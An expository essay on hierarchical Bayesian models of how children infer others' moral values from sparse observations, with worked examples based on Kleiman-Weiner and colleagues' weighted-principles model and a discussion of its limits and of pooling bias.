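# Hierarchical Bayesian inference of abstract moral theories from sparse observations

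## The learning problem and the statistical tools

Hierarchical Bayesian models of moral learning describe how a learner could infer from a few observed choices what other people care about, and how much. They come from computational cognitive science, where researchers define a problem that minds have to solve and work out what an ideal learner would conclude from the same evidence. These models represent a moral outlook as a set of general principles, each with a number attached, and treat moral learning as estimating those numbers.

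Suppose a five-year-old girl has seen her father keep the last slice of cake for her brother when a neighbour's boy also wanted it, her aunt share an umbrella with a stranger, and a teacher scold a pupil for pushing. Although she has seen few such examples, she will soon have views on whether a shopkeeper may hire his own brother, or whether a nurse may treat a friend first, and she will apply them to people she has never met.

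Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, argue that children cannot learn to make moral judgments case by case. Their judgments have to rest on principles general enough to cover situations that nobody they know has experienced, and some principles have to count for more than others. The researchers call a weighted set of principles for valuing other people a "moral theory", a technical use of the term that is much narrower than a philosopher's. A weight is a number for how much a principle counts when someone decides or judges.

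### Why copying is not enough

Imitating adults is a simpler alternative, but it still requires the child to guess the principle behind an adult's act. When the father favoured Tom in sharing out the cake, he also favoured his own son, a relative, the smaller of two boys, and the one who asked first. All of these descriptions fit, but they imply different choices about the next slice, so the child cannot copy him without choosing among them. Imitation also gives her no guidance when principles conflict, such as when one cousin and five strangers need help at once, unless she has seen an adult face that same choice.

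The evidence is noisy as well. Children rarely hear anyone state the principles or their weights, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out. They see rewards, punishments and adult decisions, which reflect the adults' own moral theories only indirectly. The father, for example, may have acted as he did because he was tired and Tom was nearest. A single set of weights can hardly be inborn, since societies disagree about them, for example about whether hiring a relative is corruption or a duty.

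Linguists call this kind of problem the "poverty of the stimulus", a phrase that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on grammar. It refers to the gap between the data a learner receives and the much richer knowledge the learner ends up with. One traditional conclusion is that the missing knowledge must be innate. Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, counts evolutionary ethicists, developmental psychologists and social neuroscientists among those who tend to agree that morality is part of our biological endowment, though he himself criticizes the idea.

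In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that researchers are too quick to conclude that moral traits are innate. They often treat a trait's early appearance as a sign that it is inborn, although infants are exceptionally good at learning. Her main example is a much-cited finding that babies prefer shapes that help another shape climb a hill over shapes that hinder it. Other laboratories found this preference in only 37% of their experiments.

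Hierarchical Bayesian models bear on this dispute because they show how a learner could acquire some of the guiding constraints from data. Understanding how this works requires Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift a belief. For a hypothesis h and data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the *prior*, the belief in h before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if h is true. P(h | d) is the *posterior*, the belief in h after seeing the data. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

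The girl's aunt has one free afternoon, and a cousin and a stranger need her help equally badly. The girl considers two hypotheses. If her aunt favours relatives, she will help the relative with probability 0.9; if she is impartial, with probability 0.5. The girl gives each hypothesis a prior of 0.5. The aunt helps the cousin, so the posterior probability of favouritism is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.64. After three such choices in a row, it is about 0.85.

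The girl can now predict the aunt's choice in a case she has not seen. After the first choice alone, the chance that the aunt will pick a relative next time is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. This prediction applies even though the next case involves a different relative and a lift to the station, because the hypotheses are about what the aunt values, and her first choice was only evidence for them.

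The same method works for any kind of hypothesis. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a review of how people learn causes, gives an example in which one observation raises belief in a causal diagram from 0.5 to 0.68.

The weakness of Bayesian learning from sparse data is that the conclusions are only as good as the prior. A girl who initially gave favouritism a probability of only 0.1 would reach 0.39 after the same three choices that brought the undecided girl to 0.85. Critics have long complained that modellers can pick whatever prior makes the model look good, which raises the question of where the prior should come from.

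### Bags of marbles

A hierarchical model learns much of its prior from other cases. The standard illustration, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s, uses bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but she will confidently bet that the rest are black because each earlier bag held only one color.

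Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the example into mathematics with three levels above the data:

- The marbles drawn from bag i depend on θᵢ, the true mix of colours in that bag.
- Each θᵢ depends on two quantities that describe the whole stack: β, the average mix of colours across bags, and α, which governs how closely each bag follows that average. When α is small, each bag is nearly uniform in colour. When α is large, every bag looks like the stack as a whole.
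- α and β have simple priors of their own, which the modeller has to supply.

In statistical notation θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ), where the Dirichlet is a standard probability distribution over proportions. With two colours, and with α and β known, the expected share of black in a new bag after one black draw comes to

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

where β now stands for the average share of black. In effect α is a number of imaginary marbles, already drawn from the bag in the stack's average colours, which the one real marble has to outvote. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the answer is 0.75. If experience has pushed α down to 0.02, the answer is 0.99. If the earlier bags were all mixed, so that α is 20 and β is 0.25, the answer is only 0.29, and the single marble has barely counted.

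A learner does not know α and β and has to infer them along with the contents of each bag. Kemp and colleagues gave their model twenty bags, ten all black and ten all white, and then one black marble from a new bag. Its expected share of black marbles in the new bag was 0.99. A comparison model with α and β fixed at their starting values gave 0.75, and would have given 0.75 whatever the first twenty bags contained, because the fixed values could not reflect what those bags had in common.

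People reason in a similar way. Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, and often explained that skin color is uniform within tribes but obesity is not. Kemp's group later used this experiment as a benchmark.

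"Bags in this stack are uniform in colour" is an *overhypothesis*, a piece of abstract knowledge that fixes which hypotheses to consider about a new case. In moral learning, people take the place of the bags, their choices take the place of the marbles, and each person's weights correspond to θᵢ. In a *hierarchical Bayesian model* of morality, each person's weights come from a group distribution, and the learner estimates that distribution, including its average (the group norm), at the same time as the members' weights. If members stay close to the norm, the girl can predict a stranger's choices before seeing any of them. If people differ from each other but each is consistent, the norm helps less, and she can learn a lot from one of the stranger's choices.

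### The blessing of abstraction

Learners can often infer the abstract level before they master the particulars. Kemp and colleagues distributed 64 marbles over different numbers of single-coloured bags and found that two marbles from each of 32 bags gave their model the strongest evidence that bags are uniform. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model had strong evidence about those two bags but little about bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags gave no evidence of uniformity, since there was no second marble from the same bag to compare it with. In another run, with a mixture of matching and non-matching pairs, the model's estimates were fairly certain for the stack as a whole but uncertain for every individual bag.

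In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Noah Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) named this effect the *blessing of abstraction*. Their simulated learner had to learn both general laws of cause and effect and the structure of fifty small causal systems. In most runs it found the correct laws with fewer than 30 observations per system. By about 60 per system, it identified the structures as well as a learner given the correct laws from the start. So knowledge that looks innate because it appears early and guides later learning might itself have been learned.

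The learner had some help in reaching that result. It chose among 691 candidate theories, one of which was correct and had generated the data. Learning became extremely slow when Goodman and colleagues removed every observable cue to which events were interventions from outside the system. They argue for a "minimal nativism", in which a powerful general learning mechanism works with a few crude built-in detectors. Kemp's group similarly concede that the prior at the top level has to come from somewhere, and they hope only that it can be simple enough to be uncontroversial.

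Abstract learning is fast because it combines evidence from many cases, but the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman points out that this blessing depends on the cases being similar. When they vary widely, combining them adds little, and the abstract level is also further from the data, which makes it harder to learn. In his experiment, people learned the abstract level quickly or slowly depending on how much the cases varied. A child would therefore find it harder to learn the norm of a community whose members disagree than that of a like-minded one, even with the same number of adults to watch.

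There is decent evidence that children learn this way outside morality. In a training study that Kemp's group modelled, 17-month-olds learned made-up names for four kinds of object, with two examples of each kind matching only in shape. They were then given a new object from a fifth kind and three candidates to go with it. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a replication, compared with the third expected from guessing. But the model fails to predict that children who had the same training without the names did not generalise to new kinds. *Evidence for abstract representations in children but not capuchin monkeys* (2023) reports a test with containers of items in place of bags. Preschoolers' choices matched a model that learns overhypotheses, while the monkeys chose at random.

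Adults infer causal structure less consistently. According to the review by Ambuehl and colleagues, they do well when they can intervene or when noise is low, but in one study they did no better than chance at picking the right structure out of five after watching 50 trials. Ambuehl and colleagues regard Bayesian inference as a good "as-if" description of what people conclude, but suspect that the actual process is piecemeal and local. Heyes argues that computational models and laboratory experiments can show how children could learn morality, but that only observation of their everyday lives can show how they do learn it.

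### Learning verdicts directly

A quite different way to build a moral learner is *end-to-end learning of verdicts*, which trains a flexible model, typically a neural network, to map a described case straight to a judgment. The designer supplies many cases with their verdicts and specifies no principles. If kinship matters, the model has to learn that from the pattern of verdicts.

Neural networks can acquire abstract biases as well as memorise. Kemp's group discuss a network by Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith that learned to group solid objects by shape and non-solid substances by material, much as the group's own hierarchical model did. They object that such a network does not clearly separate knowledge at different levels of abstraction, so when it succeeds, it is hard to tell which overhypothesis was responsible.

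A structured learner starts with a short list of principles and estimates only their weights, so a few choices may be enough. But if the list omits something people care about, more data will not correct the omission. An end-to-end learner avoids this risk because it has no such list, but it needs more examples. Whether the structured learner also handles unfamiliar cases better is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what "unfamiliar" means.

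### Three kinds of generalisation

The easiest test is a new case of a familiar kind. The girl has watched her aunt choose between relatives and strangers several times and must predict the next such choice. In the marble example, this corresponds to predicting the next draw from a bag that has already been sampled.

A harder test is predicting a new person's verdicts, which is like predicting the first marble drawn from an unopened bag. A hierarchical model has a clear advantage over one that treats each person separately, because it can start from the group norm. Its advantage over a network trained on everyone's verdicts at once is less obvious, because that network has also learned the average.

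The hardest test is a new kind of situation. If all the girl's evidence concerns sharing and helping, she may still have to judge someone who broke a promise in order to help a friend. Her data contain nothing about how much weight promises carry, however well she knows the group. An overhypothesis of the right form might help. Kemp's group illustrate this with a green marble drawn from a new bag. Someone who learned from earlier bags that each bag is uniform in colour will expect the rest of the new bag to be green, while someone who learned that each bag is either all black or all white will have no idea what to expect. Both lessons fit the earlier bags, and no further test with black and white marbles would distinguish the two learners.

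Most published tests of moral-learning models cover only new cases and new people. A high score on held-out cases in the same format as the training cases provides evidence about the first kind of generalisation but very little about the third.

### What others value, what to value, and what is right

Everything so far concerns inferring what other people value, which is a separate step from deciding what to value oneself. The girl might be nearly certain that her aunt favours relatives and still decide not to do so herself. Heyes makes a related distinction between learning *about* other people, where the learner treats their behaviour as a fact, and learning *from* them, where the learner ends up with knowledge similar to theirs. Bayes' rule can account for the girl's inference about her aunt but not determine whether she should adopt her aunt's values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore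 add a separate mechanism that they call meta-values, which are principles about which values to hold.

Neither step establishes what is right. A learner could precisely estimate the weights of people in a slave-owning town, and might even come to share them. Slavery would still be wrong even if the estimate accurately described the townspeople.

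## A model of moral theories as weighted principles

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model a decision maker who adds up the welfare of everyone affected, giving some people more weight than others. To infer these weights from a person's choices, a learner needs some idea of how weights lead to choices. If the learner assumes that people choose as the model describes, it can use Bayes' rule to infer the weights from a choice.

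### From welfare to choice

The model starts with a number, Rᵢ, for how well person i fares in a given outcome. This number can include pleasure, pain, achievement, knowledge, income, liberty or even purity, as long as they are all combined into a single total. Someone with what the researchers call a level-0 moral theory considers only her own R. She will not accept even a small loss to save her neighbour's house. If a choice affects only two of her neighbours, she has no reason to prefer either outcome.

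A level-1 theory adds the welfare of other people:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × Rᵢ + γᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

Uᵢ is the utility of an outcome to person i, and the sum runs over everyone else. γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about others relative to herself. αᵢⱼ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about person j in particular. α here and β below are unrelated to the same letters in the marble example. The researchers describe γ = 0.5 as weighing one's own welfare equally with that of others. Strictly, this holds only for a person whose α is 1, since someone whose α is 0.4 counts less than half as much as she does.

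This kind of utility is recursive. In a level-2 theory, the actor values other people's level-1 utilities, so she cares about her friend's child partly because her friend does. The main model stops at level 1.

People do not always take the option they value most, so the model includes some noise. The probability of choosing act a is

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

where the sum in the denominator covers all the available acts. EU(a) is the expected utility of the act, meaning the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes ever more certain to take the best option. With only two options, the probability of choosing a over b depends on the difference between them and comes to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (EU(a) − EU(b)))).

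### Six principles instead of a weight for every person

So far each α is a separate number. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate a population of 20 people, which requires 380 of these numbers. A newcomer would add 40 more, 20 for how the residents feel about him and 20 for how he feels about them, and nobody could guess any of them in advance. The researchers therefore use six principles to derive each α from the relationship between the two people.

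| Principle | When it applies | Can the learner see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self | To the actor herself | Yes |
| Kin | The two people are related | Yes |
| In-group | They share a group that their culture treats as morally relevant, such as a religion or a nationality | Yes |
| All people | Always, between any two different people | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | They have a cooperative relationship of their own, as friends or neighbours do | No |
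| Indirect reciprocity | Both belong to a wider cooperative community, such as the staff of one organisation | No |

The weight on a person is then

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚ × fₚ(i, j)

Here fₚ(i, j) is 1 if principle p applies to the pair and 0 otherwise, and wₚ is the weight that person i gives to the principle. The weights are positive and add up to one. The weight on self is used separately, to set γᵢ = 1 − w(self). The remaining term, φᵢⱼ, stands for anything else that makes i care about j, such as love. It matters mainly in the researchers' account of how learners set their own values, and it is zero in the examples below.

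The weights on different relationships add up. A cousin who is also an old friend and goes to the same church gets the weights for kin, direct reciprocity, in-group and all people, while a stranger gets only the weight for all people. The learner can therefore calculate how much an actor will care about someone she has never met, once she knows the actor's six weights and that person's relationships to the actor.

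In the 2017 model, a reciprocal tie means that two people value each other's welfare, which influences any choice that affects either of them. Most earlier formal models instead define reciprocity as a strategy for one particular game. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats the other player's last move. Kleiman-Weiner (2019), in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, points out that an agent trained to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has not thereby learned to be generous in any other game, however similar. The 2017 model makes the simplifying assumption that nobody plans ahead, so it cannot distinguish an aunt who helps a neighbour because she expects a favour in return from one who is fond of him.

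### Two theories and one choice

The girl is watching her aunt again, and this time the stakes have numbers. The aunt can do something worth 10 units of welfare to a nephew or something worth 15 to a stranger, at no cost to herself. The girl considers two moral theories:

- Theory K gives self 0.2, kin 0.6 and all people 0.2.
- Theory I gives self 0.2, kin 0.1 and all people 0.7.

The nephew's α is 0.8 under both theories (0.6 + 0.2 under K, 0.1 + 0.7 under I), but the stranger's α is 0.2 under K and 0.7 under I. An aunt who holds K therefore cares as much about her relatives as one who holds I, but less about everyone else. Under K, a stranger has to gain four times as much as a relative for the aunt to be indifferent between the two gains. Under I, the stranger has to gain only about 1.14 times as much.

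Since the weight on self is 0.2, γ is 0.8. Under K, helping the nephew has a utility of 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, and helping the stranger has a utility of 0.8 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.4. Under I, the utilities are 6.4 and 8.4. If β is 0.5, the probability that the aunt helps the nephew is 0.881 under K and 0.269 under I.

The aunt helps the nephew. If the girl began with even odds, her belief in K rises to 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269), or 0.77, and a second similar choice raises it to 0.91. She can now make predictions about people and choices she has not seen. Suppose a great-uncle whom she has never met comes home from abroad, and he and a stranger both need the aunt's help, with the same stakes as before. Or suppose the aunt can give up 5 units of her own welfare to give someone else 10.

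| | Before any choice | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in theory K | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Aunt helps the great-uncle rather than a stranger | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Aunt gives up 5 so that a stranger gains 10 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Aunt gives up 5 so that a relative gains 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The girl needs no evidence about the great-uncle to make a prediction about him, because he is kin and she has been learning the weight on kin. A learner who estimated each α separately would have learned about the nephew but nothing about the great-uncle.

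The third row is more surprising. The girl has only seen her aunt choose between two other people, with nothing at stake for the aunt herself, yet the girl has become more doubtful that her aunt would make a sacrifice for a stranger. A learner who stored verdicts of the form "nephew before stranger" would have no obvious way to reach that conclusion. The last row does not change because a relative has the same value under K and I, so the choices the girl saw gave her no evidence about sacrifices for relatives.

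This is generalisation to a different type of choice, but it is limited because both choices are about whose welfare to promote, measured in the same units and with the same weights. If the aunt had to decide whether to report a thief, K and I would account only for the welfare of the thief and his victims.

How fast the girl learns depends on β, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set to 5 in their simulations. At that setting, an aunt who holds theory I would make the first choice only about once in 22,000 times, so seeing it once would almost rule out theory I. When β is 0.5, each choice is weaker evidence. A learner who overestimates how consistent other people are will draw conclusions about their values from too little evidence.

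A learner could use what people say as evidence, as well as what they choose. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest treating a remark such as "Family comes first!" as a constraint on the order of the weights, with kin at the top. If the girl believed her aunt's remark, she could rule out theory I at once.

### Group norms and unseen ties

The even odds between K and I came from nowhere in particular. In the full model they come from what the learner knows about the actor's group. Each person's weights are a draw from a normal distribution:

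Wᵢ ~ Normal(W_norm, Σ)

W_norm is the group norm, which the learner infers along with the members' weights, and Σ sets how widely members vary around it. After the draw, the model rescales the weights to be positive and add up to one.

To see what this adds to the example, suppose the girl has watched her aunt's neighbours for years and concluded that four in five of them hold something like theory K. For a neighbour she has never seen make a choice, she would predict that he helps a relative over a stranger, at the same stakes, with probability 0.76 instead of 0.57. A single choice in a relative's favour would raise her belief that he holds K to 0.93, where the girl who started with even odds got to 0.77. (A full normal distribution allows for every mixture of weights and not just two, but it works in the same way.)

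Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues are committed to some kind of group level, but they call their particular formulas provisional. A learner could assume one norm for all of humanity, or several group norms that vary around a universal one. In the second case, she would expect every society to value kin but be less sure how much it will value outsiders. The version they use also leaves out correlations between principles. If people who put family first also tend to put their nation first, a learner with this prior cannot use one preference to predict the other.

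A more important restriction is that Σ is fixed. The learner in the 2017 model infers a group's average weights but not how closely its members keep to them, whereas the learner in the marble example could infer how uniform the bags were. She therefore gives the norm the same influence in a strict religious community as in a city where people's values vary widely. The researchers say a learner could also infer Σ, but they did not build one that does.

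The two kinds of reciprocity need priors of their own, because the learner sees who is related to whom but not who has a friendship or belongs to a circle of trust. If the aunt keeps helping one particular neighbour, she may care about everyone, or the two may be friends. The model handles this by averaging over the possible ties:

P(W | choices) ∝ Σ P(choices | W, ties) × P(W) × P(ties)

where the sum runs over every possible pattern of ties. If the aunt helps that neighbour but no other strangers, the friendship explains her behaviour better, and the weight on all people can stay low.

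For direct reciprocity, the prior is a product over pairs of people, with each pair contributing λ × exp(−λ × f(i, j)), where f(i, j) is 1 if they have such a tie (a friendship). This is meant to make the learner assume few friendships until the evidence supports more. The published article prints the formula without the minus sign, and so does the doctoral thesis that restates the model, Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*. As printed, a higher λ would make friendships more likely, but both texts describe it as making them less likely, so the omission is evidently a mistake. With the minus sign restored and λ at 1, as in the simulations, one extra friendship makes a pattern about seven times less probable under the prior, because the product counts each pair twice.

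Indirect reciprocity has a simpler prior. Each person belongs to the cooperating group with probability p, which the researchers set to 0.5, and two people have the tie only if both belong. In a population of 20, the learner must infer 20 memberships, compared with 190 possible friendships.

Some cases remain ambiguous, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of someone who is friendly with a few members of another ethnic group. He may have little bias towards his own group, or a strong bias with a handful of exceptions. A few observations of his behaviour fit both descriptions, and the researchers add that the man himself may not know which is true.

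### What a weighted sum leaves out

In this model, every moral consideration is a term in one sum. This keeps inference manageable but restricts the moral outlooks that a learner can attribute to anyone.

If a theory gives strangers any weight above zero, enough of them will outweigh a relative. If one nephew and five strangers each stand to gain 10 units, an aunt who holds theory K will help the nephew with probability 0.31, because five strangers weighted at 0.2 each outweigh one nephew weighted at 0.8. Four strangers would balance him exactly. No single set of weights describes the many parents who would not give up their own child for any number of strangers but still give money to famine relief. A weight of zero on strangers would not account for the donations, and any positive weight implies that enough strangers would outweigh the child.

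Because the model adds weights together, one relationship also cannot change how much another matters. For example, a family might disown a daughter who marries outside the faith because it values relatives only while they are believers. In the model, the weight on kin applies to every relative, so the daughter must still count for more than a stranger outside the faith. The weights are also positive, so no principle can lower anyone's standing. The model can therefore represent a man in a blood feud, who would accept a loss to see a rival clan suffer, only if each of his hatreds is a personal feeling that belongs in φ.

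The sum also doesn't depend on how welfare is distributed. Twelve slices of cake shared between two nephews give the same total whether each gets six or one gets all twelve. A modeller can partly fix this by assuming that the twelfth slice adds less to R than the first, which is plausible for cake. But someone may care about equality for its own sake, not just because the last slice is worth less.

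The sum has well-understood alternatives. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) presents several, each as a caricature of an ethical theory. In its version of contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, the decision maker compares options by how the worst-off party fares. Suppose a village can divert a stream so that a hundred households gain 1 unit each and one family loses 50. With equal weights, the sum favours diverting it, by 100 to 50. If all the households started equally well off, the contractualist decision maker would leave the stream where it is. In the paper's version of care ethics, value lies in relationships and is represented by terms that depend on how two people fare together and can't be split into a separate term for each person.

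Two of the 2017 researchers, Tenenbaum and Kleiman-Weiner, have since moved in this direction. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Reverse-Engineering the Moral Mind*, they are working with Sydney Levine on a single computational model that combines consequentialism, contractualism and deontology (the ethics of rules and duties). In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues likewise propose a "triple theory" of moral cognition. Both efforts keep weighted welfare but imply that it is only part of moral thinking.

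#### Prohibitions

Many moral rules concern the act itself and not its results: do not lie, do not break a promise, do not kill one person to save others. The main model has no place for them. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add one by changing the first step, so that a person's own utility becomes

Rᵢ − δᵢ × Dᵢ(a)

Dᵢ(a) is the degree to which act a breaks a rule that person i cares about, and δᵢ is how much person i minds. The rule may also cover intentions, for example by forbidding the use of someone's death as a means. Since the actor adds up other people's utilities, she takes their rules into account along with their welfare.

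This allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a prohibition. Suppose the aunt has promised to be elsewhere this afternoon, and breaking her word would lower her own utility by 40 units. Her utility has a weight of 0.2, so the broken promise takes 8 off the total. Helping her nephew adds 0.64 for each unit he gains. If he stands to gain 10, she will probably keep her promise, and if he stands to gain 13, she will probably break it. Some people do treat promises this way, but a finite δ cannot describe someone who regards an act as forbidden outright. A learner who watches such a person refuse larger and larger temptations will keep predicting that the next one might be large enough. Kanwal and colleagues instead assign a value of minus infinity to any act that breaks a rule.

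The appendix formula also has an odd side effect, which the paper does not discuss. The actor's scruples are part of her own utility, so they count for less when she gives that utility less weight. If two women mind breaking a promise equally but one gives her own utility half as much weight, her scruple counts half as much in her decision. The effect disappears only if the people she cares about also object to the act.

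#### Values that resist trade-off

A shared currency is a strong assumption even without prohibitions. A man asked how much money he would take to betray his friend may refuse to name a sum or be offended by the question, but R has to put the friendship and the money on one scale. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues concede that people may act as if they had several currencies that they cannot exchange, and they leave the problem to future work. They also observe that cultures differ over what counts as a moral good. Their learner takes R as given, so it cannot discover that a community regards purity as a benefit or wealth as a corruption.

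Weighing all moral values on a single scale may be a good enough approximation for everyday choices about who gets help, where people do make trade-offs. It is least reliable for the dramatic dilemmas that moral psychologists like to study, which often set a sacred value against an ordinary one.

#### Desert

The model cannot express the idea that someone has earned a larger share. If two sisters bake a cake and one does most of the work, most people would say that she has earned more of it. But both sisters are related to their father in the same way, so he gives them the same α, and none of the six principles refers to what either of them did. The researchers acknowledge that exchanges based on merit, effort or punishment need a notion of proportionality that their representation does not capture.

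Kleiman-Weiner later studied how people divide the rewards of joint work. He found that they cared about efficiency and equity, and also about how a division would make them look, since an unequal one might give them a reputation for partiality. His model for these experiments has an additional term for how the person dividing the reward expects others to judge them. This helps explain why people split things evenly in public, but he did not combine this model with the separate one for learning weights.

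#### Roles and settings

The researchers give the example of a parent who accompanies a school trip. At home she may put her own child first, but on the trip she owes the same care to every child. The model uses one set of weights for her in both settings.

A learner who uses a single set of weights for a person can be wrong about him both at home and at school. Suppose the girl sees a teacher favour a relative over a stranger once at home, and favour the stranger once at school, with the same stakes as before. Her belief in theory K is then 0.35, and she predicts that he will favour his relatives with probability 0.48 wherever he is. But he may do so every time at home and never at school. The obvious remedy is to add another level to the hierarchy. A person's weights in each setting would vary around that person's average, as members vary around a group norm. But each setting would then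 need its own evidence, and someone would have to decide what counts as a separate setting.

Relationships also change over time, but in the 2017 model a friendship either exists or doesn't. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes a general solution. Any model that turns values into probabilities of choices can also be used to infer those values. To study how people respond to betrayal, a modeller can start with a decision maker whose concern for her partner depends on how the two have treated each other. The learner could then estimate how strongly someone reciprocates and how quickly her feelings change. The proposal is sound in principle, but the learner must estimate more from the same few observations with each refinement.

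### Who chooses the principles

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the six principles themselves, and they say that there are many other ways to specify them. They cite brain-imaging studies that found signs of such principles, which suggests that the principles on the list are psychologically real, but not that the list is complete. They leave open where children would get the principles. Sensitivity to them could be innate, or children could build them from simpler concepts. The principles might also derive from the terms people would agree on if they bargained over how to live together, or from biological or cultural evolution, if groups that followed them cooperated better.

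Some items on the list are placeholders. "In-group" could mean a shared gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion, and the learner knows from the start which of these matters and who belongs. In real life, this is much of what a child has to learn. A girl growing up in Belfast, for example, must learn that religion divides people there in a way that eye colour does not. People also belong to many groups at once, some of them invisible to an observer, whereas the simulated population had two groups of equal size. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners could infer who belongs to which group from the values people share, but they did not test this.

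The modeller makes another moral decision, almost without noticing, when choosing whom to include in the sum. The "all people" principle covers everyone in the population under study. If that population excludes animals or future generations, no evidence will lead the learner to conclude that somebody cares about them.

If a principle is missing from the model, the learner will explain behaviour by the principles she has. Suppose the aunt ignores kinship and helps whoever is younger, and that her nephew was the younger one both times. The girl, who has only K and I to choose from, is 91% sure of K. She expects her aunt to help the elderly great-uncle with probability 0.83, but the aunt will help the young stranger beside him. Further choices might lead her to doubt K, but they could only move her towards I, and she could not learn from the calculation that both theories are false.

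The right list of principles also depends on the question. Researchers who later adapted the hierarchical model to the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, needed principles about age, number and obedience to traffic law, which the original six do not include. Each new domain may require new principles. That weakens the claim that the structure itself carries over to new kinds of situation, because the person who chooses the principles does part of the generalising.

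Having no list of principles also causes problems. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that a machine designed to learn values from people will learn too slowly, and handle new people and situations poorly, if it has too little built-in structure and tries to learn every α directly. Too much structure may leave it unable to express the moral theories that people hold. The researchers describe their own model as one point on that spectrum and do not argue that it is the best one.

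The second danger is that a coarse description can rule out the best policy. Kanwal and colleagues describe an online forum with two extremists, two moderates, and a fifth user who connects the two camps. In the long run, the best policy is to sanction only the extremists. A moderator who groups the fifth user with the extremists must treat all three alike, so she can't follow that policy. Sanctioning all three lowers the long-run value from −0.63 to −0.96 on the researchers' scale, and looking further ahead does not help. The example is about planning and its numbers are illustrative, but the 2017 model has the same property. Apart from φ, an actor in that model must value two people equally if they stand in the same relationships to her. Some simplifications still allow the best policy. The moderator can find it if she groups the two extremists together and the two moderates together, but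 keeps the fifth user separate.

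## What the mathematics shows about pooling and identifiability

A hierarchical learner estimates a person's values partly from the groups that person belongs to. Under a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate before collecting any data how much this improves the learner's estimates and who is worse off for it. Similar calculations show that some questions about people's values cannot be answered from their behaviour, however much of it the learner observes.

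### How pooling works

Suppose a single number, θ, from 0 to 10, describes how strongly a villager favours relatives over strangers. The girl cannot see a neighbour's θ, but each of his actions gives her a reading of it, with a random error of variance σ². Across the village, θ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The mean is the group norm, which she already knows. Real choices are not readings on a scale, so this setup matches the model of weighted principles only roughly, but pooling has the same kind of effect in both.

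After n readings with average ȳ, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | readings) ∝ exp(−n(ȳ − θ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2τ²)

The first factor is the likelihood and the second is the prior. Their product peaks where n(ȳ − θ)/σ² = (θ − μ)/τ², and solving for θ gives the pooled estimate:

θ̂ = w × ȳ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The group norm counts as σ²/τ² extra observations, like the imaginary marbles in the earlier example. If the noise variance σ² is 4 and the group variance τ² is 0.25, the norm counts as 16 observations. After eight observations of the neighbour, his own data get a weight of 8/(8 + 16), or 1/3, and the norm gets the other 2/3.

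If the girl ignored the norm and used only the neighbour's own average, her expected squared error would be σ²/n, or 0.50. For someone whose θ is a distance d from the norm, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × d²

which comes to about 0.06 + 0.44d². The first term is random error, which pooling reduces. The second is bias, which pooling introduces.

| Distance from the norm | Error from own data only | Error with pooling |
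|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 (one group standard deviation) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.83 |

Pooling cuts the average error across the village by two thirds, from 0.50 to 0.17. The break-even distance from the norm is √(2τ² + σ²/n), which here is 1 unit, or two group standard deviations. About one villager in 22 is further from the norm than that, and the girl would judge these people more accurately if she ignored which village they came from.

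### People with minority moral views

Suppose the village norm is 6 and the schoolmaster's θ is 4.5. After eight observations, the girl will on average estimate his θ at 5.5. Her errors about dissenters consistently lean towards the majority. Anyone who used her estimates to find out what the villagers want would mistake the schoolmaster for a mild conformist, and would not notice the error from the overall accuracy figures, because pooling improves her estimates for most villagers.

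The girl's best guess, given what she knows, is 5.5, because most villagers whose actions average 4.5 really are closer to 5.5 and those actions were unusual for them. But such guesses misjudge the few people who really do disagree.

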